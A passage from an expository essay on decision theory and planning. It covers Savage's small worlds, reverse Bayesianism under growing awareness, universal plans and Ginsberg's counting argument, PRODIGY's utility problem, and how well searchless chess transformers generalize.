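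Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer has a probability of 0.5, and a convertible is worth 3 units of utility to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one. Then Q is 0.75. Jones would rather win the convertible if the summer is hot, which is worth 1.5 units on average, than have a 70 percent chance of winning it in a lottery, which is worth 1.4. If the prize were cash he valued equally in any weather, he would choose as if a hot summer had a probability of 0.5. An analyst who assumed that the value of each prize didn't depend on the weather would find each set of choices coherent, but would infer two different probabilities for the same summer. Coherence within each small world therefore doesn't guarantee coherence between them.

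Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled like this in practice, but he could not find a usable test for it. He also could not give a general rule for choosing small worlds, and left the choice to judgment and experience. Shafer (1986) went further in *Savage Revisited*, holding that people construct their probabilities and preferences as well as their small worlds. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares someone's problem to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance, and for some problems a different argument is more convincing.

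### Making the judgments agree

Savage's postulates describe coherent choices but leave open how a person arrives at them. Later readers have reconstructed a procedure from his remarks. The person imagines every body of evidence that might turn up and notes what she would believe after seeing it. These gut judgments will probably conflict, so she revises the ones she trusts least until they all agree.

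Suppose Jones thinks the probability that he will take a vacation is 0.5. His employer will soon report either a good year or a bad one, and Jones thinks these equally likely. He expects to raise his probability of a vacation to 0.9 after good news and lower it to 0.3 after bad. These judgments conflict, because half of 0.9 plus half of 0.3 is 0.6. He could raise his present probability to 0.6, lower the probability after good news to 0.7, or decide that good news has only one chance in three. Any of these changes would make his judgments coherent, so he has to choose among them according to his confidence in each judgment.

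Suppose Jones decides that good news has one chance in three, and then the news is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, divides the probability of both good news and a vacation (0.3) by the probability of good news (1/3). The result is 0.9, the probability of a vacation given good news, which Jones had already settled on. He did all his thinking before the announcement, and the rule only saves him from remembering each conclusion separately. This is pure amortization, with a large effort in advance and one division afterwards. But the effort in advance doubles with each further yes-or-no question that the evidence might answer.

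### Savage revises his answers

Savage gave an example of such a revision from his own experience, using a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. The first choice is between Gamble 1, which pays $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2, which pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second is between Gamble 3, which pays $500,000 with probability 0.11, and Gamble 4, which pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10.

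Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because a small risk of getting nothing seemed too high a price for a chance at the larger fortune. He preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning were nearly equal and the prize was much bigger. Many people agree with him on both, but no utility function U permits the combination. Preferring Gamble 1 requires

0.11·U($500,000) > 0.10·U($2,500,000) + 0.01·U($0),

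and preferring Gamble 4 requires the reverse. Savage made the conflict easier to see by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the ticket drawn is numbered from 12 to 100, neither choice affects the prize. For tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. Both choices therefore depend on whether Savage would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

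Savage still felt drawn to his first answers but believed he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the extra $93.85 seems trifling. The man realizes his error when he considers that he would not spend that much on a radio if he already owned the car.

Someone more willing to take risks could have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and would have been just as coherent. Savage also allowed for people who keep both original preferences after thorough deliberation. He wrote that they would have to abandon or modify his principle, because that kind of conflict is intolerable in a theory of how people ought to choose. His own revision involved only four gambles, and he still had to find a new way of laying them out before the right answer seemed clear to him.

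### When something unplanned happens

A person with limited time will examine likely events closely and remote ones hardly at all. If a remote event then happens, Bayes' rule still gives her a probability, but it is based on judgments she never checked against her others. She would be foolish not to think again, and she may reasonably end up with a different probability. Keeping the original one makes sense only for someone who had checked all her judgments against each other in advance.

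If she never considered the event at all, she can't use Bayes' rule, because it requires her to divide by a probability she never assigned. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), which defines a state of the world as a list of what each available act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences allow four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight by splitting each old state in two.

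One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably planned for sinking, for turning back and for reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. A person can also know all the acts and consequences but miss a connection between them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever.

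Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery changes neither people's attitudes to known risks nor their preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. It follows that the old probabilities must keep their ratios to one another. If two possibilities had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a third now receives 0.2, the first two fall to 0.48 and 0.32. Ordinary Bayesian learning does the reverse when it removes a possibility and scales up the rest, so ruling out the third possibility later would restore 0.6 and 0.4. If a new act only splits the old states, the probabilities of each old state's parts add up to that state's original probability.

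The rule needs very little computation. A person picks a probability for the new possibility and multiplies every old probability by one minus that number. If her old probabilities were coherent, the new ones will be too, and she can still use all her earlier comparisons of the old possibilities. This is a clear exception to the premise that stored answers don't help with new decisions.

But the rule works equally well whether the new possibility receives a probability of 0.02 or 0.9, and the theory favours neither. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't determine anyone's initial probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the person must still decide how probable the new possibility is after discovering it.

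She might try to make that judgment early by reserving some probability for "something else", as several philosophers have proposed. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that such a catch-all means much to someone who can't say what it contains. To define it as whatever remains, she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which she lacks. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect discoveries and assign a utility to consequences they can't describe and that may not exist. Such people can set aside resources for a surprise, but they still have to work out what to do about the particular one that comes.

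### When the old ratios should change

A new possibility can also be a reason to revise the relative probabilities of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not merely warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. Given this new explanation, he should consider an affair less probable relative to a warm friendship than he did before.

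Their other everyday case describes the old alternatives in more detail without adding a new one. A moviegoer with weak French and German expects a foreign film that is either a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to her that the language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she began with a probability of 0.5 for each genre. She now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her probability for a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 0.5.

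A defender of the rule could say that she should have drawn this conclusion earlier, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of the information she needed but didn't connect it until she thought about language. Another defence is that she first notices the possibility and keeps her ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens to prompt the second step. On both accounts, she still has to do reasoning that her earlier probabilities didn't contain. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule when a discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the possibilities being compared, but deciding whether it is irrelevant also takes reasoning.

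Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two cases that make it look unlikely that a more refined rule could identify the right ratios automatically. In one, a guest hears singing from the shower of a flat and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or the tenant, Bob. It then occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. It seems natural to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely but lower both probabilities, say from 0.5 to 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the other tenant. This raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

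In the other case, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then realizes that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. Her probability for heads should stay at 0.5, and all the probability she gives to Stonehenge should come from the lion. The two cases begin with the same numbers and the same logical relations, so a rule that used only those would treat the cases alike and get at least one of them wrong.

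Mahtani suggests that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time guest in what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. If so, people partly form their attitude to a possibility before it comes to mind, though their stated probabilities don't show it. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to the same cases by separating two tasks. A person must first settle how the new set of possibilities relates to the old one, and only then can she use a rule like reverse Bayesianism to extend her probabilities to the new set.

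Economists have also loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) considers an agent who has several candidate sets of probabilities and acts on the one she trusts most. She updates each candidate by reverse Bayesianism, but a discovery can change which one she trusts most, so she may abandon her old ratios altogether. She then also has to work out in advance the alternative sets and her confidence in each.

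Someone who applied the original rule to the coin would scale heads and the lion down equally, to 0.4 each, to make room for Stonehenge at 0.2. Those probabilities are coherent and take almost no computation to reach. But she would expect a fair coin to land tails 60 percent of the time because of the picture on that side. To avoid this, she has to think about how coins work, which she had no reason to do until she considered Stonehenge.

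## Stored plans and learned rules in planning programs, 1987 to 2000

Savage thought that people could not settle in advance what to do in every contingency, even for a picnic. In the 1980s several AI researchers tried to do it for robots. A conventional planning program took a starting situation and a goal, and searched for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. If something unexpected happened partway through, the rest of the sequence might be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the program only the goal and having it work out a suitable action for every situation it could anticipate. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. A robot with such a plan repeatedly senses its situation, looks up the action and carries it out.

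His example was a robot stacking blocks in a room where a baby sometimes knocks them over or moves them. The robot doesn't have to replan after each interruption, because the plan already covers the blocks' new positions. All the searching happens beforehand, which makes universal plans an extreme case of amortization.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that a universal plan would usually be too large to store, even if working it out took no effort. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately. An entry that means "stop and think" doesn't count, since it would leave the planning until the situation arises.

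If a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and any combination of readings can occur, it faces 2^n possible situations. With three sensors there are 8 situations, and if the robot can only act or wait in each, there are 2^8, or 256, possible plans. With ten sensors there are 1,024 situations, and the number of possible plans has 309 digits.

A designer need not write out the whole table if a small electronic circuit gives the same answers, so Ginsberg counted circuits. He considered gates with two inputs and one output, which come in 16 types. To describe a circuit of g gates, one must choose a type for each gate and connect each of its inputs to one of the n sensors or g gates. One must also connect each of the robot's a actions to one of those signals. There are therefore at most

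16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size, but there are (2^a)^(2^n) plans. With ten sensors and one action, all the circuits of up to 62 gates together can produce at most 4 percent of the plans. Most plans need at least 63 gates with 10 sensors, about 31,000 with 20 and about 20 million with 30. Each additional sensor nearly doubles the size of a typical plan.

One of Ginsberg's examples was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in about 4.6 million ways, and a universal plan needs an action for each. The researcher Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for this task, but only by adding sensors designed for it, including one that detected how much of the word was already complete. Ginsberg expected chess to be harder still, because moving one piece by a square can change the best move. Later chess networks provided a test of this expectation.

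He also doubted that Schoppers's own example was simple. If the baby kept moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, so the plan would have to account for much more than the blocks' positions.

Ginsberg accepted that designers could plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and even the vaguely likely ones, but he objected to the idea of a complete plan. A robot with an incomplete plan must either make a new one when something unlisted happens or stay within the limits its designers built in. Nilsson's version of the table allowed the entry "plan", which starts a planning program. Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the problem, but thought it reduced the table to a store of plans already made. Schoppers had shown that a well-organized store could cut the time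 needed to find a plan by some 30 percent. Ginsberg considered this a small gain, because he thought most of the work was in deciding what to do when the store has no plan. Whether he was right depends on how often that happens, and he gave no probabilities.

### A circuit that spells "fruitcake"

The counting argument holds for typical functions, but not necessarily for the unusual ones that useful programs compute. Chapman (1989) pointed out in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the argument would also rule out computer vision, because almost every function of an image needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. It would rule out ordinary business data processing too. Programs can do these tasks because the tasks have structure.

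Ginsberg had noticed a similar difficulty. A computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates, so if most functions from situations to actions have no small circuit, no fast program can compute them at decision time either. He answered that people solve planning problems by working out what to do, and that machines might imitate them if the environment is predictable. Chapman replied that the same predictability lets a designer build a small circuit. Counting functions and circuits therefore gives no reason by itself to prefer computing an action to storing it.

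To make the point, Chapman spent a day writing a program called Blockhead. It has a fixed control circuit of 152 gates and a simulated visual system with a few movable markers. The circuit can move a marker in a given direction or have the visual system put it on a block with a given letter. It also receives reports on what is under each marker.

Blockhead copies a model stack of blocks. It marks the bottom block of the model, finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and puts the block in place. It then moves its marker up one block on the model and repeats until the marker is over empty space. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which by his count have 10^56 configurations, and it acts correctly in all of them. A typical plan covering that many configurations would need more than 10^53 gates.

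Blockhead can be small because it ignores almost everything about the scene. When it uncovers a block, it can use the same short routine for any pile because the letters on the blocks in the way don't matter. Its markers also serve as a memory, whereas Ginsberg's universal plans depend only on the current sensor readings. Blockhead takes many small visual steps between moves, so it still does some of the work at decision time, but it never compares alternative sequences of moves.

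As a result, Blockhead's procedure can be very inefficient. If eight of the nine blocks already stand in the right order and only the top letter is missing, it would unstack seven blocks and rebuild the tower, making at least 15 moves where one would do. Finding the fewest moves is much harder than finding some that work. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991) proves that this problem is NP-hard, and so at least as hard as deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent. Chapman also acknowledged that Pengi, a related program he had designed with Philip Agre, worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not cope with certain kinds of novel situation.

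Schoppers's universal plans use variables to exploit structure. A rule such as "if a block you need has another block on top of it, put the upper one on the table" covers all 72 ordered pairs of nine blocks. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) also objected to Ginsberg's assumption that sensors are independent. If 72 sensors report whether each of nine blocks rests directly on each of the others, their readings have 2^72 (about 5 × 10^21) combinations, but only the 4.6 million that match possible arrangements of the blocks can occur.

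That correction is not enough by itself, because a typical plan still grows almost as fast as the number of situations that can occur. Schoppers found that his actual blocks-world plans grow only as the cube of the number of blocks, and he attributed the difference to the variables. Doubling the blocks from 9 to 18 multiplies the number of arrangements by about 128 billion but the size of such a plan by only about 8.

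Schoppers's first reply to Ginsberg, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), described universal plans as caches, which are stores of results kept for reuse. A cache takes up memory but makes the average response faster. Schoppers thought either extreme in how much to store was a mistake, but he wanted robots to store more than Ginsberg did. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguished plans that give an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted this distinction. The remaining question was how much to store, which depends on the situations a robot meets and how much they have in common.

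### Plans that are both small and fast

The blocks world has a small universal plan, but other structured domains may not. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström proved a limit that applies even to quite simple domains. They required a universal plan to be sound, meaning that it calls only for actions the robot can carry out and reports success exactly when the robot has reached the goal. They also required it to be complete in the weak sense that a robot following it will reach the goal from any situation where the goal is reachable, in a finite but possibly very large number of steps.

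A plan is small here if its size and working memory grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A plan is fast if the time to choose each action also grows polynomially. The theorem is that small, fast universal plans cannot be complete for every planning domain unless the polynomial hierarchy, a classification of problems by difficulty, collapses.

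The proof turns logical puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle is a set of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be made true or false so that every clause is satisfied. This problem, known as 3SAT, is NP-complete. Jonsson and colleagues constructed a single planning domain for all the puzzles with n variables. The robot can make each variable true or false but can't change it afterwards. It can tick a clause once one of its three terms is true. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked, and there are at most 8n³ of them. The starting situation specifies the puzzle by having every clause that isn't in it already ticked.

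In a puzzle with the clauses "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z", for example, only these two clauses lack a tick at the start. The robot can make z true and then tick each clause. In general, the robot can reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It never needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps, because each useful step makes something new true and nothing true ever becomes false.

With a small, fast universal plan for this domain, one could quickly solve every puzzle with n variables by setting up the starting situation, following the plan and checking whether it reached the goal. Complexity theorists call such an aid advice. It may depend on the length of the problem but not on the particular problem, and preparing it may take any amount of work. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that if polynomial-sized advice made NP-complete problems solvable in polynomial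 time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

The first level of the hierarchy includes questions about whether something exists, such as a solution to a 3SAT puzzle. The second includes questions with two layers, such as whether some choice of values for half the variables makes a formula true whatever values the other half take. Each further level adds another alternation between "some" and "every". In a collapse, all problems above the second level would turn out to belong to the second level. Most complexity theorists believe this doesn't happen.

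Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, had reached the same conclusion about universal plans that always take a shortest route to the goal. Jonsson and colleagues extended it to plans that may take any route. Their result also holds no matter how long the plan takes to prepare. No amount of training would be enough in these domains, however often decisions recur, because no small, fast plan exists.

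The obstacle disappears if the plan is allowed to be either large or slow. A large plan can store the first action of a shortest solution for every situation. In a domain with n yes-or-no facts, there may be 2^n entries, but a robot can find the right one by checking the n facts one after another. A slow plan can be a planning program of fixed size that searches from the current situation, carries out the first action of the solution and then searches again.

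A program that searches again after every action may never reach its goal, depending on which solutions it picks. Jonsson and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to switch on p and can also switch q on or off. When q is on, its planner returns "switch q off, then switch p on", and when q is off, it returns "switch q on, then switch p on". Either plan works if the agent completes it. But an agent that replans after every action will switch q on and off forever, even though each action is the first step of a correct plan. Always choosing a shortest solution prevents this, because each action then brings the agent one step nearer the goal.

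An agent can also save memory and computing time by taking more actions. For domains where the agent can reverse every action, Jonsson and colleagues proposed a small program that chooses among the possible actions at random. It will eventually reach any reachable goal. But in a domain described by only ten yes-or-no facts, their general bound requires more than 5 billion steps before the program can report with 90 percent confidence that a goal is unreachable. They also compared a randomized planner with a conventional one on several domains, and neither was consistently faster.

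The theorem is about the worst case. It implies that any small, fast plan will fail in some situations in domains like the one built from puzzles, but not how often a robot would meet those situations. The result holds even when no action undoes anything, no action has more than two preconditions, and every solution is fairly short. But in the proof, the starting situation can encode any logical puzzle, including the hardest, and a robot's ordinary surroundings may rarely or never do that.

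### Why PRODIGY slowed down as it learned

Stored knowledge can also slow down each decision, as Steven Minton found in the 1980s when he added a learning component to a planning program called PRODIGY. As it searches for a plan, PRODIGY chooses which branch of the search to extend, which goal to pursue, which kind of action to use and which objects to apply it to. The learning component used the record of a search to explain why particular choices had succeeded or failed, then turned the explanations into rules for future choices.

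Francis and Ram explain in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* (1994) that PRODIGY could become slower as it learned rules meant to reduce searching. It had to check all its rules at every step of a search, and with enough rules, the checking took more time than the rules saved. Researchers call this the utility problem.

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the remedy in general terms. The total benefit of applying a rule has to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, *Explanation-Based Learning*, give Minton's formula:

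utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average matching cost.

The average saving is the time a rule saves when PRODIGY uses it. The frequency of application is the probability that the rule applies when PRODIGY checks it, and the matching cost is the time the check takes. PRODIGY discards any rule whose utility is negative.

Suppose a rule saves 100 milliseconds when it applies and takes 1 millisecond to check. If it applies once in 50 checks, its utility is 100 × 0.02 − 1, or 1 millisecond per check. If it applies only once in 200 checks, its utility is −0.5 milliseconds. A thousand such rules would slow each step by half a second on average.

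Checking learned rules takes computation, which makes rare decisions even harder to cover than the break-even rule suggests. An agent trains only once, so over enough decisions, training even for a rare type can save more computation than it took. But the agent checks its rules at every decision, so making a hundred times as many decisions multiplies both the savings and the computation spent on checking by a hundred. In the long-tailed Zipf illustration (a = 1.1), suppose that each rule covers one type of decision and that using it once saves 1,000 times as much computation as checking it once takes. Only the 62 most common types are then worth a rule, and 62 percent of decisions fall outside them however long the agent operates. The agent can cover more decisions if one rule covers many types, or if it can find the relevant rules without checking all the others.

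Francis and Ram worked out when checking a library of rules takes more time than the rules save. Without rules, a search that considers b options at each of d steps examines b^d states. Perfect rules would reduce this to d. With 3 options and 8 steps, the search shrinks from 6,561 states to 8. If each state takes 1 millisecond to examine, the rules save 6,553 milliseconds, so they speed up the search if checking them takes less than about 819 milliseconds per state. At 0.1 milliseconds per rule, the library can hold about 8,190 rules before it slows the search down. For a problem with only 4 steps, perfect rules reduce the search from 81 states to 4, and the limit falls to about 190 rules, so a library that greatly speeds up the longer problem can slow down the shorter one.

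If a program eventually learns all the rules it needs, its library stops growing and may never reach the limit. Francis and Ram warn that in an open-ended environment, or across many domains, the library may grow until the time spent checking it cancels the benefit. They expected this to be less of a problem for programs that retrieve one old solution at the start and adapt it, because these search their memory only once per problem. In the eight-step example, such a program could spend up to 6,553 milliseconds on that search if each adaptation step took 1 millisecond.

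Minton made PRODIGY selective about which learned rules it kept. Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book on the project (*Book Review*, 1991) reports that the program simplified its rules so that it could check them faster, monitored them in use and typically kept only about 20 percent. Minton tested it on several hundred problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. In all three, the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from handwritten rules. In two of them, it also did better than a method that stored whole sequences of actions.

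Minton generated the problems at random, so PRODIGY was reusing its rules on problems it had not solved before. This is evidence against the premise that stored answers don't help with new decisions. But all the problems came from three small domains, and the improvement was modest. If rules remove options at every step, their advantage should grow exponentially with solution length, and Zito-Wolf found no clear demonstration of that in Minton's data. Minton also ordered the training problems from easy to hard, because PRODIGY usually learned better rules from simple ones.

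Other domains were less favourable. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) traces PRODIGY's success to nonrecursive explanations, which don't include the same explanation again as a step. A recursive explanation of how to clear a tower of five blocks, for example, might repeat one step for each block and yield a rule that fits only towers of five. The theory also predicts that a program can sometimes match PRODIGY's learning by analysing a domain's description, without solving any practice problems.

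Even a correct rule can stop being worth keeping. Subramanian and Hunter (1992), in *Measuring Utility and the Design of Provably Good EBL Algorithms*, estimated the usefulness of learned rules for a given distribution of problems. If that distribution changes, a rule that applied once in 50 checks may apply only once in 200, and the program then runs faster without it.

### From optimal action to coherence

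Acting optimally for one goal in every situation is a strong form of coherence. Suppose an agent gives utility 1 to reaching its goal and 0 to everything else, and knows exactly what its actions do. To maximize expected utility, it must reach the goal whenever it can. The theorem of Jonsson and colleagues implies that no small, fast stored plan can ensure this in every domain unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A universal plan also serves only one goal, which is a problem for an agent whose goals change. In a domain with ten yes-or-no facts, a goal can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible goals.

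The difficulty arises only when the agent has a demanding goal. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is coherent whatever it does, so it needs no computation to be coherent.

Partial coherence is much easier. Suppose a stored plan fails only in situations that together have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The agent would get through 1,000 independent decisions without a failure about 90 percent of the time, and neither the counting argument nor the theorem rules out a small, fast plan that fails this rarely. PRODIGY limits errors in another way, by deriving its rules from the same description of the domain that it uses for searching. Discarding a rule therefore slows it down but doesn't make its plans wrong. If the description contains an error, the rules will contain it too.

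Rare failures matter more when someone else chooses the situations. The dean in the money-pump example arranges his offers to exploit the candidate's preferences, and an opponent who knows where a stored plan fails can bring about those situations repeatedly. The agent could protect itself by planning afresh in situations where its stored plan is unreliable, but it must first recognize them. Ginsberg thought the only effective way to recognize them was to label them in the plan itself, which requires the designer to identify them in advance.

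## Chess and Go with and without search

Modern chess programs provide a fair test of Ginsberg's doubts about stored plans for chess. Most combine a learned evaluation of positions with a search through possible continuations, and researchers can remove the search to measure how well the program plays without it.

### A chess network that doesn't search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games played in one month on Lichess, an online chess server. For every legal move in every position, the chess program Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce the estimates. To play,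 the network rates each legal move and chooses the highest-rated one, without examining any replies.

A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so labelling one took about 1.5 seconds. All the labelling took as much computation as choosing about 510 million moves by fresh search, at 1.5 seconds each. The network chooses a move in 57 milliseconds, which saves about 1.44 seconds, so it makes up for the labelling after about 530 million moves. Someone who played ten games a day, at 40 moves a game, would need about 3,600 years to reach that number. A busy server would need very little time, since the month of games used for training contains more positions than that. These figures leave out the computation used to train the network and assume its moves are as good as Stockfish's, which they aren't.

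On the usual Elo scale, a chess player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 on Lichess in fast games against people. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs, with ratings on a separate scale.

Another entrant was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Both programs learned by playing against themselves, and both use Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network recommends, that have turned out well so far or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network estimates who is winning, and the program uses that estimate to update its rating of each move along the line. Leela can also play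 without this search, either by taking the network's recommended move directly or by using the network to rate the position after each legal move.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | none | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Leela, recommended move | none | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| Leela, rating each move's result | none beyond one move | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
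| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish as used for labelling | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% | 1.5 s |
| Stockfish | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% | 1.5 s |

The transformer finished 412 points below the engine that labelled its data, which by the standard formula gives it an expected score of about 9 percent against that engine. Search added 440 points to the better of Leela's two searchless versions. Leela with search played far better than the transformer and took only about twice as long per move, so combining training with search was the most efficient way to reach strong play. The entrants differ in training and in how much of a game's history they receive, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what search contributes.

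How a program distributes its search also affects its strength. Both versions of Stockfish used about 1.5 seconds per position. The labelling version spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, while the ordinary version could concentrate on promising moves and finished 224 points higher.

On Lichess, the network's rating against other programs was also 2299, nearly 600 points below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions in which a program would play on, ratings are calibrated differently for the two groups, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably.

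### New positions that training covers

Only 14.7 percent of the positions in the test games also appeared in the training data, and most of those came from the first few moves. The test set counts each position once, however often it came up, so the share of repeats would be higher in actual play. The puzzles are a stricter test, because only 1.33 percent of them started from a position in the training data. The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, and a solution counted only if every move was correct. At least 94 percent of the puzzles were therefore both new to the network and solved.

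The network's training on some positions helped it to judge others. It has only one parameter for every 57 estimates in its training data, so it could not have stored them all as a list. A position can thus be new and still covered, which contradicts the argument's third premise, that a new decision gets no benefit from stored answers. Coverage depends on structure that positions share, which a count of exact repeats doesn't measure. An agent that treated each distinct position as a separate type of decision would therefore put the unseen mass in this test set at about 85 percent and wrongly conclude that training had little to offer.

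Training on the most frequent positions was a poor way to cover the others. A smaller network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on all distinct positions equally solved 83.3 percent of a set of puzzles, but only 49.9 percent when positions appeared in training as often as they do in real games. The break-even rule favours training for common types if each type needs its own training. Here, varied examples helped more because each one also helped with positions outside the training set.

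The rarity of a position still matters. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studies AlphaZero-style programs playing four simpler board games. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of positions followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0, which gives a longer tail than the exponent of 1.1 used in the earlier illustration. Random play produced a similar pattern, so the tail seems to come mainly from the way games branch.

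In Connect Four, the programs' errors increased smoothly as positions became rarer. If the programs had learned each position separately, their errors would have jumped at some point as positions became rarer. Errors were smallest on common positions, even though these are the hardest for a conventional solver because more of the game remains to be played. Larger networks made smaller errors.

The most common positions are also not always the most important. In checkers and the African game Oware, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions are among the most common. Beyond a certain size, larger networks judged these endings better but judged the more important early positions worse, and they played worse overall.

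### Chess with unfamiliar pieces, openings and goals

Nearly every chess position after the opening is new in its details, but most are of a familiar kind. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (October 2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained another 270-million-parameter network on the same collection of Stockfish choices, but left out whole kinds of position. They removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. The network learned to name Stockfish's best move, and nothing prevented it from naming an illegal one.

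The researchers tested it on the kinds of position they had removed and on shuffled starting positions. Some of the shuffled positions came from Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns under a few restrictions. They also built extreme positions in which White has a king, two to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's top ten |
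|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
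| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over to unfamiliar puzzles much better than its ability to choose the best move. It made only four illegal moves in these puzzles, each time moving a piece that had to stay where it was to shield the king. It avoided that mistake in the other 338 puzzles that contained such a piece.

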